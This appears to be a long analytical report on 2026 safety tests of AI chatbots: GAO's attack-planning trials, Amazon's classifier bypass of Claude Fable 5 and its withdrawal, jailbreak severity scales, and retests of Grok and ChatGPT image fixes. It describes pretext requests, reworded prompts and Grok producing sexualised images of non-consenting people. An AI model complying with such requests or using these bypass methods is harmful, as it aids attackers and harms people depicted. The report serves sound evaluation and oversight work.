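GAO tested each chatbot only once. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons between the chatbots. The results therefore can't show whether Claude is safer than Grok, especially as the chatbots faced different scenarios.

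One success per chatbot shows that each could be made to help, but not how often. If the four tests were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that a similar attempt would work could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 100%.

GAO also didn't compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search. It acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots assembled it into viable plans within hours, rather than weeks or months. Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift, meaning how much a tool adds to what a person could already do. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. Its tests therefore don't confirm its judgement that the work would otherwise take weeks or months.

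The UK AI Security Institute has made such a comparison. It asked people without scientific expertise to write instructions for a laboratory procedure, some with leading AI models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher for those with AI, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. That result can't be applied to GAO's scenarios, where useful information may be easier or harder to find online. A similar experiment would be needed to show whether the chatbots gave GAO's investigators a large advantage or merely saved them some searching.

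In a related objection, OpenAI argued that GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT supplied from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. The investigators had drawn on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO referred OpenAI to its account of the method and replied that ChatGPT had in the end provided information that someone could use in an attack. A real attacker would also combine sources, so the mixture is realistic, but it makes ChatGPT's contribution harder to judge.

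### "An older version"

The companies didn't claim that their safeguards had worked. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings, according to the Associated Press report that WFTV published as *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Anthropic asked for enough detail to reproduce the findings, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

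SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, pointed out that GAO had used paid US accounts, which the company treats as lower risk than free or foreign ones. That may explain some of GAO's success with Grok. But it is a weak defence of the product, because it means anyone in the United States with a payment card may face lighter moderation.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four companies told GAO they had since improved their safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC that the tests took place months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Google also said GAO had tested earlier models.

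This is true, and it limits what GAO's report can establish about the products people were using in November. Tests by OpenAI and SecureBio suggest that GPT-6 Astra refuses more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is itself newer than any model GAO could have tested that spring. But the reply doesn't excuse the failures of the earlier versions. Their developers had judged them safe enough to release, and the public was using them when GAO's investigators got round the safeguards.

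OpenAI was the only one of the four to offer a direct comparison. It gave GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 responses from GAO's test, and Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Astra also refused the requests behind three responses that OpenAI considered contrary to its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO didn't independently verify OpenAI's result.

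If those three responses were among the 325, ChatGPT followed OpenAI's policies more than 99% of the time, and GAO still obtained information it considered usable. Either the three bad answers were enough, or some of the answers OpenAI considers acceptable became useful when combined. Either way, the high rate of acceptable answers was poor evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined user.

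The replay also turned GAO's adaptive attack into a fixed set of attacks. The investigators would presumably have tried something else when Astra newly refused, and the replay gives little indication of how long they would have needed to find another attack that worked.

A later version of a model does not necessarily have better safeguards. Franco's results suggest that Claude Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted what those models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly, but says the changes only partly solved the problem.

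Companies can nearly always respond to a government audit by saying that they have since replaced the model it tested. GAO's work ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and the report became public a month later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so the report was bound to describe a product that had changed. If replacing a model were enough to answer an adverse finding, developers could dismiss any slow and careful outside test by keeping to their normal release schedule.

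GAO could settle much of the dispute by repeating the test on current versions, again without warning and with investigators free to change their approach. Adding a second group that uses only a search engine would answer Anthropic's objection. This need not take long, because getting the information took less than 12 hours per chatbot, though checking it safely would take longer. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the original investigation, plans a hearing on AI safety early in the new Congress and is considering legislation to require more rigorous testing.

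## Claude Fable 5: from sign-off to withdrawal and return

GAO's findings led to plans for a Senate hearing. Five months earlier, a finding that Anthropic considered minor had led to Claude Fable 5 being taken off the market in little more than a day. The US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, and Anthropic withdrew it from all customers for nearly three weeks.

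### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 is a restricted version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to a small group of companies so they could fix their own software before attackers found the flaws. At the time, it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted on launch day that less than three months had passed since then.

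Anthropic's launch post described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model "that we've made safe for general use". The company relied heavily on classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. An attacker should therefore get no more help with hacking from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's system card reported that the two performed similarly on cybersecurity tests.

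Anthropic said the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. As evidence, it cited a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding faults. Participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and outside red-teaming organisations also failed to find one, according to ITPro.

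Anthropic acknowledged that probably nobody could completely rule out universal jailbreaks. i-SCOOP reported that the UK AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one during brief testing. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic did not say whether testers had found any partial jailbreaks.

Three days later, in its statement on the suspension, Anthropic gave a larger total of thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, the UK Institute, private organisations and its own staff. It said the tests showed that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model, but gave no figures for the comparison. It repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak but did not mention the Institute's early progress.

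### From a phone call to a withdrawal

Amazon has invested at least \$13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies to receive Mythos Preview. Its researchers tested Fable 5 after the launch and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs how the finding reached the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning,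 according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and offered no details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan's source also said the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable 5 a national security threat.

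A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

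### The government's reasons

According to Anthropic, the letter did not specify the security concern, so most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials. They said the bypass gave access to dangerous abilities. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness", saying it had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the fault or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, publicly called the issue serious but easy to resolve.

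Officials also had reasons to distrust Anthropic that were unrelated to Fable 5's classifiers. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

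If that is correct, Amazon's finding may have given officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted. The severity of the government's response is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the bypass was.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" and relied on powers never designed for AI systems that people use over the internet.

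### How narrow was the bypass?

Anthropic first replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. After two weeks of further tests, it reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

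Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. Anthropic had given her the report, presumably hoping for a favourable opinion, but she is one of the few outsiders to have commented after reading it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also judged the bypass minor at most, but acknowledged that this rested on very limited knowledge of the details.

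The tests on weaker models are good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing an attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the same method could have obtained. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a bypass could matter much more if someone used it on software with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes repeated Amazon's examples on other models. Trying the bypass on harder software would address the government's concern more directly.

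Anthropic also changed how it described the finding. On 12 June it called the bypass "narrow". On 30 June it distinguished narrow harmful jailbreaks, which yield a specific dangerous behaviour, from minor ones, which only let through requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. It put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in the minor category.

That description fits the vulnerabilities better than the exploit code. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic classed finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk work, which the classifiers only partly block. It classed developing exploits as high-risk work, which the classifiers are meant to block. Amazon's demonstration may have been harmless because so many models could write it, but the safeguards still seem to have allowed a kind of output they were meant to stop.

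That week, a hacker made a separate claim on social media to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic rejected the claim in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, and it remains disputed. It doesn't appear to have prompted the export controls, since Anthropic traced the order to Amazon's report and understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

### What a reader could infer from the launch claim

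The statement "No universal jailbreak found" was true on 9 June and remained true after Amazon found its bypass. Nobody has claimed that Amazon's method worked across a wide range of forbidden requests, and Anthropic had said openly that it expected narrower bypasses. Customers who read the statement carefully could infer that skilled people had looked for a broad way round the safeguards and failed, and that finding one would probably take considerable effort.

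Readers had no grounds to infer that Fable 5 would block every hacking request, or even that testers had failed to get one through. Anthropic had made no claim about partial jailbreaks. But readers were more likely to notice phrases such as "safe for general use", which include no exceptions.

The 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing were also weaker evidence than they seem. If universal jailbreaks were found at random and at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one would be compatible with a rate of up to about one every 330 hours. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of the first 100 million spent an hour trying to break it, they would match the bug bounty's total hours. Most would be less skilled than the bounty hunters, but some would bring ideas that nobody had tried.

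The Amazon finding did contradict a different claim in the launch announcement, that the classifiers would send cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. In at least some cases, Fable 5 had answered them itself. Officials could therefore reasonably say that the product had not behaved as described, even if Anthropic had reasonable grounds to say that its main safety claim had survived.

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer can currently guarantee that for a chatbot. Anthropic argued that if the whole industry had to withdraw models over one narrow bypass, new releases would essentially halt. The government eventually accepted a fix that Anthropic didn't claim was perfect.

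### The fix and its cost

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington on Sunday 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. The government first restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, allowing a group of US organisations to use it again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may contain information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure does not cover adaptive attacks, and the company did not publish the number of attempts behind it or say how much the researchers varied the wording.

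When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 receives it instead. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. So if the company is right that the bypass exposed nothing special, the fix does little to limit what an attacker can obtain. The fix is more valuable if officials were right to worry about what else attackers might obtain with the technique, because it keeps such requests away from the stronger model.

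The new classifier's main drawback is that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how large the increase was. At launch, Anthropic had reported that the classifiers diverted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure predates the fix and covers all subjects, so it doesn't measure the fix's effect on programmers.

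Even an accurate classifier can block many harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches it but also blocks 1% of the rest. It will block about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. A developer can reduce that number by making the classifier less strict, which risks missing more attacks, or by building one that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

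Anthropic chose strict safeguards from the start, and Dianne Penn, one of its executives, conceded at launch that they might initially block some benign requests (Fortune, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout*, whose publisher discloses a connection to Amazon's board, reports that after the return some users complained that Fable 5 had become more restrictive with code and would not answer basic questions about biology. The new classifier targeted cybersecurity, so it probably had little to do with the biology complaints. Anthropic replied that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 for now and that it would work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

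Before the withdrawal, thezvi had defended this trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that without strict classifiers Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 at all, and customers would have had Opus for everything, which is clearly worse than having Opus answer 5% of the time. The argument is strongest for people who rarely touch the blocked subjects, and he reported almost no trouble himself. A security professional may pay for Fable but have Opus handle much of her work.

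The evidence that the fix works comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The company reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published no success rate from those tests. CAISI's agreement is useful because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls and had no obvious interest in flattering Anthropic. But by Anthropic's account, CAISI gave the same praise to the old safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed, so customers can't tell from that praise how much the new classifier improved them.

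No outside group appears to have published a retest of Amazon's technique on Fable 5. Later outside tests, such as FAR.AI's comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, measured the model's resistance to other attacks.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued about how serious the bypass was without an agreed way to measure it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies with access to Mythos. It published an early version a few days later.

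The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

| What the assessor scores | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond the attacker's existing tools | Expert-level help with severe consequences |
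| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public |

A jailbreak that gives an attacker no new capability is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. For other jailbreaks, the assessor can raise the provisional level but not lower it. A narrow jailbreak might deserve a higher rating, for example, if it revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block it.

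The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before anyone else would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every vulnerability scanner can detect Log4Shell. This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but a rating can therefore fall even if the safeguard has not improved.

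By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would presumably rate CJS-0, since weaker models produced the same results. An official who believed that the technique could reach Mythos-level abilities would give it a much higher score. With the scale, both sides could at least have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, and then tested it. The government would still have had to decide what to do with the result. Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but the draft doesn't specify a level at which a company should withdraw a model.

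The company also set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme for researchers to submit them. In August, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cited the Fable 5 case to argue that researchers still lacked a reliable way to report what they find.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It uses nearly the same four questions, each scored from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* called the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new one. In the Forum's version, capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating, so a jailbreak can't rate highly just because it is easy to find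 and use.

The Forum's version has the advantage of including OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its drafting partners. But the Forum advises against relying on it yet. It is taking comments until 21 December and has yet to test the framework on a range of jailbreaks, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum appears to have published a rating of a newly discovered jailbreak, so it isn't yet known whether two assessors with opposing interests would score the same jailbreak similarly.

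## Retests after a fix was announced: images and violence

No outsider appears to have published a retest of Anthropic's fix for Claude Fable 5, but outsiders did check some fixes to image generators in 2026. Reporters tested Grok after the social network X announced that it had stopped the chatbot from undressing people in photographs. A security company tested ChatGPT after OpenAI said it had fixed a fault that let users make fake nudes of real people.

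### What a good retest needs

A tester should start from the developer's exact words and their date. "Grok no longer edits photographs of real people" covers every product that uses Grok, while "the Grok account no longer does so" covers only one. Under the narrower claim, a failure in another Grok product may fall outside what the developer promised, although it harms the person in the photograph just as much. The date shows which version the developer was describing. Without it, the developer can reply that the product has since changed, as the four companies did to GAO.

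To check an announced fix, a tester needs the prompts that exposed the fault, some new variants and a count of the results. Suppose 50 prompts produced a forbidden image 40 times before the fix. If the same prompts still produce 38, the fix does little or hasn't reached the product. If the original prompts produce none but 50 variants produce 30, the developer has probably blocked particular wordings and left the behaviour in place. Two images from the variants would suggest a much broader fix that still sometimes fails. The tester has to report the number of attempts as well as the number of failures.

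A second round of testing some weeks later is worthwhile because a new version can undo a fix, and because a developer may patch only the reported examples. The second round should repeat the first round's prompts and add new ones. If the tester changes all the prompts, a difference in results could come from the prompts rather than the image generator. Both rounds should also include some harmless requests, because a generator that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

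Few public retests do all of this. Steven Adler made an early attempt when he tested GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update. The Reuters test of Grok is one of the more complete retests.

### What X announced about Grok

Users of X can ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter posted photographs. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking the chatbot to undress photographs of women and children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

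*Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (Malwarebytes, 2026) reports that xAI first described the problem as "isolated" and said it was urgently fixing lapses in its safeguards. On 8 January, X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users. According to DW, X's safety team announced on 14 January that technical measures now stopped "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. The restriction also applied to paying users. X also said it would block everyone from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Later tests set out to check this announcement.

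Both measures applied only to Grok on X, not to its separate app or website. "The Grok account" is the one that replies to public posts on X. The legal restriction also covers the version of Grok inside X, but only in certain countries, which X did not name. Someone who read only a headline saying that X had stopped Grok from undressing people would have expected the separate app to refuse too.

The restriction on illegal images is particularly hard to check. In Britain, a new offence of creating intimate images without consent, or asking for them to be created, came into force on 6 February, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. If X was waiting for that law, a British user could have got such an image in January without contradicting the announcement. X would have to publish a list of the countries where the restriction applies before anyone could check whether it had kept this part of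 its promise.

### Nine reporters and their own photographs

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test by six men and three women on the Reuters staff in the United States and Britain. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

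The reporters invented a story for each request. They told Grok that the picture showed a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed to the change, and sometimes that the person was shy or had survived abuse. They did not try to bypass the model's safeguards. These requests were easier to judge than most real ones because they stated that the subject did not consent. Ordinarily, someone who asks for a swimsuit picture may be editing a photograph of herself, and the model has no way to check.

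Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of the 55 first-round prompts (82%), according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the purpose was to degrade the person. Grok made more images after one reporter told it that a colleague had seen the pictures and was crying.

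The first round ran from 14 to 16 January and the second on 27 and 28 January, five days after Reuters first asked the companies for comment. In the second round, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. X and xAI did not answer detailed questions, including whether they had changed anything between the rounds. xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies."

Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. xAI therefore could not credibly argue that the requests were too ambiguous for any current system to refuse.

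The Reuters retest has a dated announcement, counts for both rounds and a comparison with other products. It has no results for the same prompts from before the fix, so it can't show how much the January measures achieved. The first round also began on the day of the announcement, when the measures may not have reached every user. An incomplete rollout can't explain the results of the second round, almost two weeks later.

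### Whether the rate fell

The share of prompts that produced a sexualised image dropped by 14 percentage points between the rounds. Reuters said it could not tell whether this came from changes to the model or policy, or from chance.

Chance alone could explain the fall Reuters saw between the two rounds. Over both rounds, Grok produced 74 sexualised images from 98 prompts. If those 74 had been spread at random among the prompts, a difference at least as extreme would appear about 15% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they treat a difference as real. The margin of error on the fall is about 17 percentage points either way, so the results are compatible with anything from a rise of three points to a fall of 32.

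Even that calculation probably overstates the evidence for an improvement, because it assumes the prompts were independent. Nine people wrote them, and some were follow-ups in a conversation where Grok had already complied. Reuters would have needed about 140 independent prompts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 82% to 67%.

A test this small could easily miss a real improvement, so the result doesn't show that nothing changed. But even a fall too large to be due to chance wouldn't have shown that a safeguard caused it. The two rounds had different numbers of prompts, so the sets can't have been identical, and the second may have contained more requests of a kind that Grok tended to refuse.

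The failed prompts are also hard to interpret. Of the 24 that produced no sexualised image of the subject, Grok described only seven as inappropriate. In other cases it didn't respond, gave a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person. A safeguard can cause any of these, but an overloaded server can also cause a missing response or a generic error.

The second round is much better evidence of how high the risk was than of whether it was rising or falling. Grok produced 29 images from 43 prompts, so two weeks after the announcement it was probably still complying with between 52% and 80% of requests like these.

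### The part of the fix that held

The measure X described most precisely had an effect. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images in the same large numbers. In the week after the announcement, the account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis. It still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, which are also revealing but don't match the example in X's statement.

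This is the clearest case of a Grok safeguard holding under outside scrutiny. It mattered a good deal because images from the public account appeared under the victim's own posts, where her friends and colleagues could see them. Someone who makes an image privately can still send it to them, but has to choose to do so.

It is less clear how much the new filter contributed. X had restricted the account to paying users six days earlier, which by itself sharply reduced the number of images. Reuters gave no count of prompts and refusals for the public account, so there is no rate to compare with the 82% and the 67%. A proper retest would have used a paid account to send the same prompts to the public account, the chatbot inside X and the separate app, to show which of them the restriction covered.

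AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January, five days after the announcement. It found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, Euronews (2026) reported. This shows that people could still obtain sexual images, but not how often their requests succeeded. If most people who used the image tool that day wanted sexual pictures, most of the conversations would be sexual even if Grok refused many requests.

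In June, WIRED found that Grok's image service was still hosting realistic sexualised pictures of famous women. xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Removing known images helps the women in them but doesn't stop users from making more. A retest that checked only the old links would have missed any new images and recorded a complete success.

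### What regulators did with the announcement

Officials had to respond to X's statement before anyone had tested it properly. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator of online services, had opened an investigation two days before the announcement. On 15 January Ofcom (2026) called the new measures "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully, and on 26 January it opened its own investigation.

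According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so it is investigating X as the operator of a social network. If Grok refuses a request on X but accepts it in the separate app, the investigation may cover only the refusal.

Ofcom's *Transparency notice* says that the regulator's researchers would examine X, and Grok on X, in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices it controlled. This could have been the best retest of the January fix, since Ofcom can also demand internal documents and compare them with what its researchers see. Ofcom does not appear to have published the results.

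By October the investigation had led to one fix, to a different safeguard, X's age check for pornography. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), accounts that had not proved their age could still access pornography behind the check in certain circumstances. Ofcom told X, which changed the system immediately. Ofcom now says that X consistently restricts this material, and it has stopped pursuing the child safety parts of its case, although it may return to them.

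This fix is more convincing than most, because Ofcom, an outside body with access to evidence, found the fault and was satisfied enough with the change to narrow a formal investigation. But Ofcom doesn't describe a test after the repair or say how many accounts it or X checked. It also says the fault arose only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom had reached no finding on the images themselves by 14 October. It could eventually fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

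The Commission is mainly investigating whether X assessed the risks before it added Grok's functions to the network. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists the duties at issue under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms. They include reducing the risk of illegal content and sending the Commission a special report before introducing a function that would greatly change the platform's risks. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other matters, such as its paid verification badges.

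Vergnolle, who has studied X's earlier risk reports, writes that none of the three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but judged that X's controls were managing it, and classed its spread as low risk. X had in effect approved its safeguards without accounting for Grok, which soon defeated them. Vergnolle's article is an opinion piece, and X may argue that the reports did not have to cover Grok. She argues that they did, because each variant of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to assess.

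On 3 December she still considered the outcome of the Commission's case open. A new EU ban had taken effect the day before. It covers AI systems whose purpose is to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best remedy when the Commission has not yet enforced the old ones.

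The ban at least makes the quality of a fix a legal question. A company whose system refuses the exact prompts from a newspaper story but accepts slight variations would have trouble calling its measures reasonable. To show that a system does this, a regulator would have to test variations and count how many it accepts.

Thirty-five US state attorneys general wrote to ask xAI how it planned to prevent such images. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, while Reuters was running its first round of tests.

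### ChatGPT and the changed prompt

ChatGPT refused all the Reuters prompts, but those were plain requests. In February 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security company, published a method for getting ChatGPT to generate tasteful nudes, then more explicit ones, and then to add the faces of public figures. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Mindgard then changed the prompt and still got concerning images, according to Malwarebytes.

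Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* carries the BBC's report of the same dispute, in which the researchers described an "alternative approach" and showed the BBC a new image made with it. The difference between the two accounts affects how serious the failure looks. If a small change to the old prompt was enough, OpenAI had blocked little more than a particular wording, but if Mindgard needed a different method, the fix may have blocked the original method without blocking the new one.

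A second fault followed in May. People were sharing a prompt that made ChatGPT produce strange, supposedly funny pictures. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reports that changing a word or two of the prompt made the pictures graphic. The BBC described violent and sexualised images of computer-generated adults. Mindgard told OpenAI in May and received an automated reply, according to Nairametrics. Mindgard easily got round OpenAI's first attempt to block the prompt. OpenAI later told the BBC that it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, but Mindgard said further small changes still worked.

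Besides the new safeguards, the BBC understood that OpenAI was still monitoring the problem and adding protections to discourage the model from producing images in response to the prompt. OpenAI gave no figure for how often the prompt or its variants succeeded before or after these changes.

Protections of that kind depend on recognising a request, which helps explain why changing a word can defeat them. A classifier that examines the finished picture has an advantage, because a violent image looks the same however the user asked for it. Few failures in a retest with widely varied wording would be good evidence that the classifier was working.

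Mindgard sells this kind of testing, and its article recommends that organisations pay for independent red-teaming. It therefore gains when a developer's fix fails, and has less reason to publicise one that works. The BBC saw some of the images, so there is little reason to doubt that they exist. But reports of the case don't give the number of variants Mindgard tried, so readers can't tell how often an attacker would succeed.

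The same jailbreak also worked on Grok, where it produced more sexual images than violent ones. Mindgard concludes that guardrails reduce risk but don't remove a model's ability to draw such images. That fits the research on covered behaviours, although testing one jailbreak on two products can't show what either model has retained.

For both ChatGPT faults, the public record includes an announced fix and at least one successful variant, but no success rate and no independent second round of testing. Either company could supply much of this missing information without revealing a usable prompt. Mindgard could publish how many variants it tried and how many worked on each date, and OpenAI could test every new version against a sealed set of them and publish the results.

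## Records from deployment: ChatGPT and users in distress

Most people who strain ChatGPT's safeguards around suicide and self-harm are unhappy and do so unintentionally, whereas Mindgard's researchers were deliberately trying to get past its image safeguards. Some of these users talk to the chatbot for hours or come back to it for months. OpenAI can count their conversations, unlike attacks that nobody has tried yet, and some of the conversations have become evidence in court.

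### Why long conversations are harder

Since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and direct suicidal users to professional help. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that August after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI admitted that these safeguards are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious it was.

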